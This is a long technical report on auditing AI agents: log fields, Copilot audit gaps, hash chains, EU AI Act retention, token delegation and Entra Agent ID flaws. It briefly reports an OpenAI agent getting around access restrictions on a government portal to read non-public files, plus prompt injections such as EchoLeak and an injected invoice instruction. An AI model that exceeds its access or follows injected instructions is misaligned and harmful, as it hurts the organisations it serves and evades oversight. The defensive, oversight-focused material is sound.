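Even a complete list of files would not explain why an agent opened them. Several recent papers propose fuller records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight groups of fields that cover an action from the model's proposal to its effects. The fields record the proposed action separately from the command that ran, so an investigator can tell whether the model or the surrounding software introduced an error. They also record whether the agent was working in a test or a live environment.

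The table combines these proposals and applies them to Ruth's invoice. Its last column is based on the fields Microsoft documents for Copilot today.

| What to record | Ruth's payment | Copilot's audit entry |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ruth | User ID |
| Agent | `invoice-agent`, with its version | Agent's ID, name and version |
| Task | Her request to pay invoice 4471 | IDs of the messages, without their text |
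| Tool call and arguments | `pay_invoice`, with the amount and the receiving account | Plugins and type of access; no general field for arguments |
| Resource | Invoice 4471 in the finance system | Files, emails and other items, with sensitivity labels |
| Decision and rule | Allowed, under version 3 of the payment policy | Details of a policy that blocked or restricted access |
| Result | Payment made, with its reference number | Success or failure for each item |
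| Links between steps | IDs of the request and the previous step | IDs of the conversation and its messages |

A tool call's arguments often determine whether the action was acceptable. An entry that records only `send_email` would look the same whether the message went to the printing firm or to an attacker. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues more generally that one missing field can make it impossible to decide whether an action followed a policy, however many other events the log contains.

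An approval must also come from a trustworthy source. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in its chat window. The agent logs the click, but the authorisation server has no record of a permission covering that email and attachment. The click shows that something happened in the interface under the user's account. The email violates the firm's policy, which requires a permission from the server. Bindschaedler and colleagues would have the approver sign the specific action and would also store the question the approver saw.

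Microsoft's audit log does not include the text of Copilot's prompts or answers, which is most of what an investigator would want from the model's side. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft leaves this text out deliberately, because prompts can contain personal or confidential information that an intruder with an administrator's account could harvest from the log. Microsoft applies the same rule to the text of emails. Authorised staff can retrieve prompts and answers through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence in legal cases.

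For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft stores the conversation separately and puts only its ID in the audit entry. Another tool "attempts to retrieve" the text when an investigator opens the entry. Some channels are excluded from logging. A customer can also choose to keep no conversation text, in which case it can still learn that Ruth used an agent, but not what she asked it to do.

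Storing the text outside the log is reasonable, but an auditor cannot tell from an ID whether anyone has changed the text since. Bindschaedler and colleagues log a hash of the text, which is a short value computed from the text that changes if the text does. They encrypt the text and store it elsewhere. An auditor who receives the key for one event can then read and check that event without seeing the others.

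Copilot's audit log entries now also have a field that marks a resource in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. The field is useful for known kinds of attack, but it probably would not have flagged EchoLeak, because that attack's email got past Microsoft's classifier.

Documented fields and events do not always appear in the log. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, changed a test agent's settings and waited a day for the log entries listed in Microsoft's documentation, but four kinds never arrived. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the recording of its conversations, published the changes and then questioned the agent anonymously, without any of these steps being logged. Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too and fixed it by early October 2025. In November two of the four kinds were missing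 again, and both were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault.

### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as an answer to doubts about records. The usual technique is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. The software computes each hash from the entry's contents together with the previous hash, and the first entry uses the fixed word `GENESIS` because nothing precedes it:

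*hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

H is a standard function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. Here is a chain for an agent that reads two files and sends a report, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
1  read budget.xlsx     previous=GENESIS  hash=a41c
2  read salaries.xlsx   previous=a41c     hash=7be0
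3  send report.docx     previous=7be0     hash=d952
```

If an intruder later changes `salaries.xlsx` to `holidays.xlsx` in entry 2, an auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets a different value, say `19f3`, instead of `7be0`. If the intruder also replaces the hash in entry 2, the new hash does not match the one stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch at entry 3.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards so that the log looks consistent. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Operators can detect either change only if a person or service outside the intruder's control holds a copy of the latest hash, here `d952`. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that supplies this hash so that operators can keep it elsewhere in append-only storage.

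With these precautions, the technique works well and adds little delay. In tests on simulated agent activity, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm. Their full system added about 48 microseconds per event.

Now suppose that the software never logs the reading of `salaries.xlsx`, as Copilot failed to log some files:

```
1  read budget.xlsx     previous=GENESIS  hash=a41c
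2  send report.docx     previous=a41c     hash=60bd
```

Every hash in this log is correct, and an outside copy of `60bd` would match. Numbering the entries does not reveal a missing one, because the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry. The chain protects the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, but does not ensure that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

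Zhao proves that no improvement to the chain can close this gap. An agent could send two approved emails and log both, or it could also send a third, unapproved email and leave it out of the log. The agent's log would be identical in both cases, including the signatures, so any method that reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both. If that verdict is that every email had approval, it is wrong in the second case.

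The remedy is a second record that the agent's own software does not write, such as the log of a mail server through which all email must pass. *Hearsay* (2026) tests a version of this for the harness, the software that runs an agent. A separate process records every request that the harness sends to the model and every reply. Comparing this ledger with the harness's own log reveals entries that the harness omitted, invented or altered. Zhao reports that the ledger caught all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a hash chain over the harness's log caught none. The ledger would have confirmed that PocketOS's agent wrote its confession, but it cannot show whether an agent's statements are true.

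A ledger of this kind would probably have exposed the gap in Copilot's record, because a model cannot summarise a file without receiving its text, even if its answer does not link to the file. An entry written by the file store would have done the same. But Copilot's reads did not produce the `FileAccessed` entries that a user's reads do, so customers had nothing to compare Copilot's record with.

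## The EU AI Act and other rules on how long agent logs are kept

Companies often discover an intrusion months after it began, and by then the log entries may be gone, because some cloud services delete them after 90 days or less. The EU's AI Act will require logs from certain AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but the rule will apply no earlier than December 2027 and won't cover most office agents. Payment-card, health and financial rules set longer periods for particular kinds of record. Data protection law limits how long companies may keep an agent's log, which can contain almost everything users have told the agent.

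### Who must keep logs under the AI Act

The Act imposes logging duties only on systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system may present a risk or when someone has substantially modified it. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and by the deployer, which uses it.

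Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must work out what to record. The article does not mention the user an agent acted for or the permissions it used. Monitoring an agent would be difficult without a record of these details, but a provider could argue that a log omitting them complies.

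The EU AI Act sets nearly identical log retention rules for providers in Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and for deployers in Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*). Each party must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

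Providers must keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. An authority examining a system after three years could read how its logging was supposed to work but might find no logs from the first two and a half years.

Deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", which matters for agents that run as cloud services. If Ruth's employer rents a recruitment agent, the vendor probably holds the record of the agent's tool calls. If the vendor offers no export, the employer may be required to keep very little. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but many cannot prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

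The duty also covers only logs that the AI system itself generates. In the Drift theft, the best evidence was in the records of GitHub, AWS and Salesforce. Even if Drift had been a high-risk system, Article 19 would probably not have required Salesloft to keep its GitHub log.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. The second, the only one that could apply to most office agents, covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list spans eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. An agent used in one of these areas qualifies only if the list names its specific use.

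The list does not include paying invoices or writing code, so Ruth's agent and the one at PocketOS would both fall outside it. So would a sales agent that looks for likely buyers. Profiling people always makes a system high-risk if Annex III already covers that system, but not otherwise. Agents that rank job applicants or score the creditworthiness of individuals are high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that credit checks covering only companies do not count as high-risk. The draft is less clear about sole traders. It treats them as natural persons even in their business dealings, but one of its examples exempts a system that uses business data to score the owner of an unincorporated business.

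A system on the list can be exempt from high-risk status if it does no profiling and performs only a narrow or preparatory task. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) gives sorting documents into fixed categories and detecting duplicates as examples. Labelling documents as more or less useful to the person deciding does not qualify. Adding a human who approves each decision does not by itself exempt a system.

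Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the high-risk classification either. If one agent extracts facts from applications, another scores them and a third drafts the rejections, the draft guidelines would treat all three as one high-risk system, because together they influence decisions about individuals.

According to the European Commission, a general-purpose assistant that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking applicants.

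A company that uses an ordinary agent for a high-risk purpose may itself become the provider, and would then be responsible for the logging capabilities in Article 12. This could be hard with someone else's product. The original provider normally has to help, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when the Commission adopts them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

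### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The logging duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Older guides still show the original dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

Lawmakers attributed the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for logging to follow.

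The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it allows the Commission to relax Articles 12 and 19 for certain products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a system went on sale, so a vendor that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could keep selling it to new customers without the logging duty, provided the design does not change significantly. Few vendors are likely to leave an agent's design unchanged for long, and they will have to decide whether a new language model or an extra tool is a significant change.

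### Longer minimums and shorter defaults

Other rules already apply to some agents because of the data they handle. Requirement 10.5.1 of PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose on businesses that handle card data, requires those businesses to keep audit logs for twelve months, with the latest three months immediately available. If Ruth's agent could reach card numbers, this rule would probably cover its access whether or not the agent counted as high-risk in the EU.

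The security rule under HIPAA, the US health information law, requires organisations to record activity in systems that hold patient data and to keep required documentation for six years. HIPAA is often quoted as requiring six years of logs, but the rule does not plainly classify every raw log entry as documentation. Keeping access logs for six years is therefore a cautious reading of the rule.

Financial retention rules mostly cover business records. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokerage firms to keep ledgers for six years and business communications for three. Under MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, firms must keep communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. An agent's message to a client could fall under either rule, but the record of which files the agent read before writing it might not.

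Cloud services, by contrast, often delete logs within months unless the customer pays for longer storage or exports them. The cloud figures below are the defaults documented as of 2025.

| Rule or service | What it covers | Period | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs that high-risk AI systems generate | At least 6 months, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs of other systems the agent uses |
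| PCI DSS | Audit logs of systems that handle card data | At least 12 months | Systems with no connection to card data |
| HIPAA security rule | Required security documentation | 6 years | Possibly raw access logs |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokerage firms' business records | 3 or 6 years, by type | Most security logs |
| MiFID II | Communications about client orders | 5 years, up to 7 on request | Most security logs |
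| AWS CloudTrail event history | Management operations, such as changes to settings | 90 days | Reads of individual stored files |
| Google Cloud, administrator activity | Changes to settings and resources | 400 days | Reads of data |
| Google Cloud, data access | Reads and changes of data | 30 days | Most services, until the customer switches it on |
| Microsoft 365 standard audit | User and administrator activity, including Copilot | 180 days | Text of prompts and answers |
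| GitHub audit log | Changes to accounts and repositories | 180 days | Git operations such as copying code, after 7 days |

Microsoft's standard log retention period was 90 days until October 2023, when the company doubled it to 180. The change followed an intrusion into US government email accounts, after which officials criticised Microsoft for charging extra for useful logs.

An investigator also needs the coverage column to judge how useful a retention period is. A customer could keep CloudTrail's management events for ten years and still not know whether an agent had opened a particular file.

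### What a 90-day log would have missed in the Drift theft

Salesloft has said that the intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, but the exact start date is not public. Assume that access began on 1 March and that an investigation began on 28 August, the day Google's investigators reported the theft of the email tokens. The gap is then 180 days:

*30 days left in March + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 28 days in August = 180*

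A log that goes back 90 days from 28 August starts on 30 May. The first 90 days of the intrusion, from 1 March to 29 May, are gone. Other retention periods give very different results:

| Log kept for | Earliest entry on 28 August | What the log could still show |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21 August | Nothing before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August |
| 30 days | 29 July | The queries against Salesforce, but not the GitHub intrusion |
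| 90 days | 30 May | The queries and the last weeks of the GitHub intrusion |
| 180 days | 1 March | The whole period, with no day to spare |
| 12 months | 28 August 2024 | The whole period and the six months before it |

Six calendar months would reach back to 28 February, so under this assumption the AI Act's minimum would be just long enough, if it applied to the relevant log. If access began on 31 March, the gap would shrink to 150 days, and a log kept for 90 days would still miss the first 60 days.

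These dates hold only if someone stops the automatic deletion on 28 August. If the investigators took three weeks to do so, the 90-day log would start on 20 June. They also need some records from before the intrusion, because if the oldest entry already shows the intruder inside, they cannot tell whether the intruder arrived that day or months earlier.

Late discovery is not unusual. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and read non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. By then, logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted, and logs kept for 90 days would have been six days from deletion. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had spent months that year reviewing logs of its agents'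 activity.

### The duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars companies from keeping every agent log for years if the logs contain personal data. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and allows a company to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). An agent's log contains personal data even if it records only names, times and network addresses. Full prompts can also include an employee's illness, a customer's complaint or a colleague's salary.

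The GDPR does not set a retention period in days, so the company has to choose one and justify it. It can usually justify keeping logs that another EU law requires. A company that uses a high-risk agent today cannot yet rely on the AI Act for this, because the logging duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in security, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people in the log. That argument is fairly strong for keeping access records for a year, but much weaker for keeping every employee's conversations that long.

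The AI Act does not override these limits. The Omnibus restates that data protection law applies to personal data that companies process under the Act, and Articles 19 and 26(6) allow that law to change the six-month period. The six-month minimum for keeping logs also does not justify recording every prompt in them.

A log of full prompts is valuable to thieves as well as investigators. The Drift thieves searched support cases for passwords and keys that customers had pasted into them, and employees paste the same things into prompts to an agent. Microsoft keeps prompts out of its audit log partly for this reason. If a company keeps prompts for twelve months instead of one, a thief who copies the log once gets roughly twelve times as many.

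### How a lawsuit stopped OpenAI's deletions

A court can suspend a deletion schedule, as one did in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train language models. The publishers in the case wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, and argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

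OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that keeping the logs broke its promises to users, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose agreements with OpenAI provided for no retention. Other companies that sent requests through OpenAI's API, including requests from their own agents, could find that OpenAI still held text they expected it to delete after 30 days. These companies were not parties to the lawsuit and may not have known about it. A court can therefore override a supplier's usual deletion period, and only text the supplier never stored is certain to be unaffected.

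The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs. Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025, and the duty ended as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI described the chats as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order existed. The publishers therefore got a large body of evidence from chats that OpenAI had kept without the preservation order. That order now looks broader than the case needed, although nobody could have been sure of that in May 2025.

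### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The most useful compromise is to set separate retention periods for metadata and content. Ruth's employer could keep metadata (such as who asked, which agent acted, which tool it called and what resulted) for twelve months, and delete the text of prompts, documents and answers after 90 days. The metadata is still personal data, but it reveals far less than the content.

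The shorter period can make an incident harder to investigate. If the employer discovered after five months that an invoice contained an injected instruction, the metadata would show a payment to the wrong account but not the text that led the model to make it. If the employer had kept a hash of that text, it could still check whether a copy in the mail archive was the document the agent read. Someone can recover a short, predictable message from a plain hash by hashing likely messages until one matches. Adding a secret random value to the message before hashing prevents this.

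Retention periods can also depend on what an agent can do. Goli argues that summarising public documents requires less detailed records than moving money or changing production systems. Ruth's employer might keep the full text for a year when a payment goes to a new account, but for only a month after a request for a summary.

How long logs should be kept also depends on how long people have to object to an agent's actions. If a supplier has six months to dispute a payment, deleting the relevant entries after three makes the dispute much harder to settle. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

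Encrypting the log reduces the harm if someone steals it. The agent's software can encrypt each prompt with a public key, while only a small group of investigators holds the private key needed to decrypt it. An intruder on the agent's server could then read new prompts as they arrive but could not decrypt the old ones. Using a different key pair each month also makes deletion easier. If the company destroys every copy of March's private key, March's prompts become unreadable in the main store and in every backup.

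A legal hold suspends deletion of records that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. It works best when it names particular accounts, systems and dates, because a hold on everything becomes unlimited retention, which the GDPR forbids. Someone has to be responsible for ending it. In the Drift example, a hold placed on 28 August would have preserved entries from 30 May onwards in a 90-day log. A customer's hold would not have covered Salesloft's records, so customers need contracts that require suppliers to preserve logs on request.

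The Omnibus similarly allows the EU's AI Office to order companies it supervises to keep any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office supervises, among others, many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A company therefore needs a way to stop deletion quickly, even if it never expects to be sued.

The agent should have no credential that can write to the stored log. A separate program can receive the entries and save them under another account, so that even an agent with permissions as broad as those of the one at PocketOS cannot delete its own history. Some cloud storage can also prevent everyone, including administrators, from deleting a record before a set date. This protects strongly against tampering but makes mistakes hard to correct. If a company locks unencrypted prompts for a year, it has to wait until the year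 is over to erase personal data that should never have been in them. Encrypting the prompts first would let the company make that data unreadable sooner by destroying the key.

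## NIST's 2026 project and the protocols for agent identity and delegation

A company can tell from its logs which agent acted for which employee only if the agent's token contained both names, however long it keeps the logs. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST proposed a project on giving agents their own identities and limited authority from the people they work for. Published standards already cover most of what this requires. Together they can establish which agent made a payment, on whose authority, and how much that person had authorized it to spend, but not that the person wanted that particular payment.

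### What NIST proposed

The proposal came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible uses of agents inside an organisation. Agents could help staff with everyday work such as managing calendars, analyse security data and act on it, or develop and deploy software, as PocketOS's agent did.

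The project would not at first cover outside agents from untrusted sources. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents and use them to answer questions. Copilot was doing little more than that when EchoLeak exploited it, so the project might not cover a similar flaw, although the paper includes questions about prompt injection.

Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last only as long as a task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue and revoke its keys. On authorisation, they ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action or convey its intent. They also ask about agents that combine data from several sources, because a user might be allowed to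 see each source but not the combined answer.

The questions on logging cover how to make records of actions and intent tamper-proof and how to connect them to a person's authorisation. Those on prompt injection cover preventing it and limiting the damage after it succeeds.

NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk. The listing still called the project "planned", while NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE has released a summary of the responses and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but it has yet to release the draft project description.

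Meanwhile, NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post based partly on the comments, warns against sharing employees' passwords with agents, giving agents long-lived keys and relying too heavily on human approval. NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. A company that deploys agents today still has no tested NIST design to copy and must assemble its own.

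### An identity for the running program

An agent's software first has to prove to other systems which program it is. The easiest method is a key stored in a file, but anyone who can read the file can use the key, as PocketOS discovered. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), one of the standards NIST is considering, gives running software an identity without a stored key. A companion program called SPIRE puts it into practice:

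1. An administrator registers the features by which SPIRE can recognise the invoice agent, such as its software image and the system account it runs under, and assigns it a name like `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`.
2. When the agent's software starts, it asks a SPIRE service on the same machine for an identity. The service finds out from the operating system which program is asking and compares its features with the registered ones.
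3. If they match, SPIRE issues a signed certificate or token, typically valid for an hour or less, and replaces it before it expires.

A thief who copies such a credential has little time to use it. SPIFFE would have helped Drift less, because Salesforce would also have had to accept SPIFFE identities in place of the OAuth tokens that customers had approved.

SPIFFE identifies a program but not the task it is doing. If one copy of the program serves forty clerks, all their requests carry the same identity, as with a shared service account. A prompt injection does not change the program, so SPIRE would keep renewing the identity of an agent that was following an attacker's instructions.

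### Two names and one destination

OAuth token exchange adds the identity of the person the agent is acting for. The agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens, a `subject_token` for Ruth and an `actor_token` for itself. The request also names the service to call and the permissions needed. The actor token could be one that SPIRE issued, if the server accepts it. The server checks both tokens, applies its own rules and signs a new token with Ruth in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. Ruth's original token can include a `may_act` field naming the party allowed to act for her, which stops other programs from claiming that role.

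The server can also limit the new token to one service by naming that service in the token's `aud` (audience) field. Suppose the invoice agent also uses a translation tool run by another company. If the tool's operator tried to use the agent's translation token at the finance system, the finance system would refuse it because the audience is wrong. This only works if the receiving service checks the field.

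The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, requires this check from servers that follow its authorisation rules. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as `pay_invoice`, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's application that calls them. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, explains that a separate authorisation server deals with the user and issues short-lived tokens for one MCP server. The July 2026 revision of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that clients must name the intended server when they request a token, and servers must verify that each token was issued for them. The requirement for clients dates from June 2025, but WorkOS finds that both are still widely omitted.

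The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification leaves two larger gaps. Tokens get this protection only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability", and authorisation is itself optional. Local tools, which run on the same machine as the agent, should take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program. A coding agent with a long-lived, unrestricted key in those settings can therefore comply fully with MCP.

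The July revision also changed how clients identify themselves. Many used to register automatically with each authorisation server, which gave them a new identifier every time. The revision deprecates this method. Instead, the client's developer publishes a description of the client at a web address, which serves as its identifier. An authorisation server can then recognise the same application across many customers, but cannot tell which copy is running. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment has more parties than a user and an application, and that these parties may belong to different organisations.

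### One invoice and two agents

Suppose Ruth's company splits the work. The invoice agent reads invoices and decides what is due, and a separate payment agent makes the payments. At 10:00 Ruth asks the invoice agent to pay invoice 4471, which is for €1,200. Three tokens carry her authority:

| Field | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who presents it | Invoice agent | Invoice agent | Payment agent |
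| Where it is valid (`aud`) | Finance system | Payment agent | Finance system |
| Person (`sub`) | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| Acting party (`act`) | Invoice agent | Invoice agent | Payment agent, with the invoice agent nested inside |
| Permission | Read invoices and make payments | Make payments | Pay invoice 4471, up to €1,200 |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:15 | 10:10 | 10:05 |

The invoice agent reads the invoice with token 1, then exchanges it for token 2, which does not permit reading and is valid only at the payment agent. The payment agent exchanges token 2 for token 3 and presents it to the finance system. The finance system checks the signature, the audience, the expiry time and the limit, then pays the invoice and records that Ruth and both agents were involved.

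The nested name is only a record. The token exchange standard requires services to base access decisions on the person and the current agent, not on earlier agents in the chain. If the company no longer trusts the invoice agent, it has to block that agent at the authorisation server, because the finance system ignores nested names when deciding whether to allow a payment.

An ordinary scope cannot express "invoice 4471, up to €1,200". An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST mentions as a remedy for coarse scopes, allows structured permissions:

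```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "invoice": "4471",
  "max_amount": "1200.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

The extension defines the `type` field and a few others. The company has to define `invoice` and `max_amount` itself and program the finance system to enforce them. The limit applies to each request separately, so the payment agent could present token 3 twice before 10:05 and pay €2,400. To prevent this, the finance system has to track which invoices it has already paid.

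Token 2 has a more serious weakness. Until the payment agent exchanges it, the token permits that agent to make any payment Ruth can make. An attacker who controls the payment agent can request a token for a different invoice, and the authorisation server has no basis for rejecting the request. Token exchange also does not require each new token to carry fewer permissions than the last, because the server's own rules determine what the new token permits. It would be safer for the invoice agent to obtain a token with the €1,200 limit before it hands anything to the payment agent.

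### Limits that the next agent cannot remove

Macaroons, tokens that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the invoice agent add the limit without contacting the authorisation server. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right code or work out the key from the code.

The finance system has a secret key, *K*, and issues the first permission with a code computed from it. The invoice agent then adds two restrictions, each time using the previous code as the key:

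*s₀ = HMAC(K, "Ruth, through the invoice agent, may read invoices and make payments")*

*s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only payments")*

*s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only invoice 4471, up to €1,200")*

It passes the three texts and *s₂* to the payment agent but keeps *s₀* and *s₁* to itself. The payment agent can add another restriction by using *s₂* as a key. It would need *s₁* to remove the €1,200 limit, but it cannot compute *s₁* from *s₂*. If it changes 4471 to 4472, the texts no longer match the code. The finance system detects either kind of tampering by recomputing every step from *K*, and then checks that the payment satisfies all the restrictions.

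The payment agent therefore never has a general permission to make payments, which removes the weakness of token 2. The arithmetic guarantees that permissions are narrowed, whereas under token exchange the narrowing depends on the server's configuration.

Every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key and could use it to create new macaroons. This is acceptable within one finance system but not if an outside bank must also check the token. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first permission together with a new public key and gives the matching private key to the invoice agent. The invoice agent uses that private key to sign its restrictions and another new public key, then passes on only the newest private key. The bank can check the whole chain of signatures with the issuer's public key but cannot issue tokens of its own.

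Macaroons and Biscuits are normally bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it within its limits. Any holder can also add a restriction, so a restriction by itself doesn't show who added it. If the company wants both agents' names in the finance log, it still needs signed identities such as those in the `act` field.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities, was in preview early in 2026 and generally available by 1 May, judging by the title of the company's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026).

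An administrator or developer creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and then creates agent identities from it. Ruth's company might have one blueprint for invoice agents and a separate identity for each department's agent. The blueprint has the credentials for signing in, and each agent identity has its own permissions (Compass Security, 2026). Microsoft recommends one identity per agent and tells developers to delete the identity when they remove the agent.

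An agent can act under its own identity or on behalf of the user who called it. It can also have its own user account if it needs a mailbox or another service designed for people. That account makes it look more like an employee to other systems, so an administrator looking for agents has to search the company's user accounts as well as its software accounts.

Every blueprint and agent identity must have a sponsor at creation. The sponsor is responsible for business decisions, such as whether the company still needs the agent, and can disable or delete it. Sponsors cannot change credentials or other technical settings, which an owner manages. Owners are optional, and if an agent has none, only an administrator can replace its credentials.

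Microsoft says every agent "needs a human sponsor", but its documentation also accepts certain groups. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. A group makes it more likely that somebody is available in an emergency, but it also makes it easier for each member to assume that another is watching the agent. If an agent's creator names no sponsor, Entra usually assigns the creator automatically, which satisfies the rule without showing that anyone has accepted the responsibility. Microsoft offers workflows that update sponsors when people leave.

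Entra's logging for agents is less separate than the phrase "agent logs" suggests. Agent events appear in the ordinary audit and sign-in logs under existing names. When someone creates an agent identity, for example, the log entry is "Add service principal", the same as for an ordinary program's account. A field called `agentType` distinguishes the two:

```
activity="Add service principal" agentType=agenticAppInstance
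activity="Add service principal" agentType=notAgentic
```

This lets companies keep using their monitoring tools, but older alerts that don't check the field will treat agents as ordinary software. Agent sign-ins can appear in any of four sign-in logs. Microsoft notes that a program retrieving audit entries must send a particular header to receive the value that marks an agent's user account. An auditor should therefore create a test agent and check that the company's own copy of the log identifies it correctly. Even a complete Entra log would not show the payment of invoice 4471, because Entra logs only sign-ins and changes to accounts.

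### Flaws that came with the old design

The most serious published flaw in Agent ID was in a new administrator role. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that people with this role could make themselves owners of almost any program's account in the company, including accounts unrelated to agents, then add a credential and sign in as that program. In a demonstration, Silverfort used the role to take over an account with Global Administrator rights, the most powerful in Entra.

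Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it on 1 March. Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April, while the platform was still in preview. An attacker needed an account with the role, and few companies had assigned it. But Entra's interface did not mark the role as privileged, so administrators might have assigned it without much thought. About 99% of customers of Silverfort, which sells identity security, had at least one privileged program account that an attacker could take over. Slightly more than half of the customers already used agent identities, and nearly half of those that did had more than 100.

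According to Silverfort, Microsoft implemented agent identities as a special type of service principal, Entra's older kind of account for programs, so a permission intended for agent identities applied to service principals in general.

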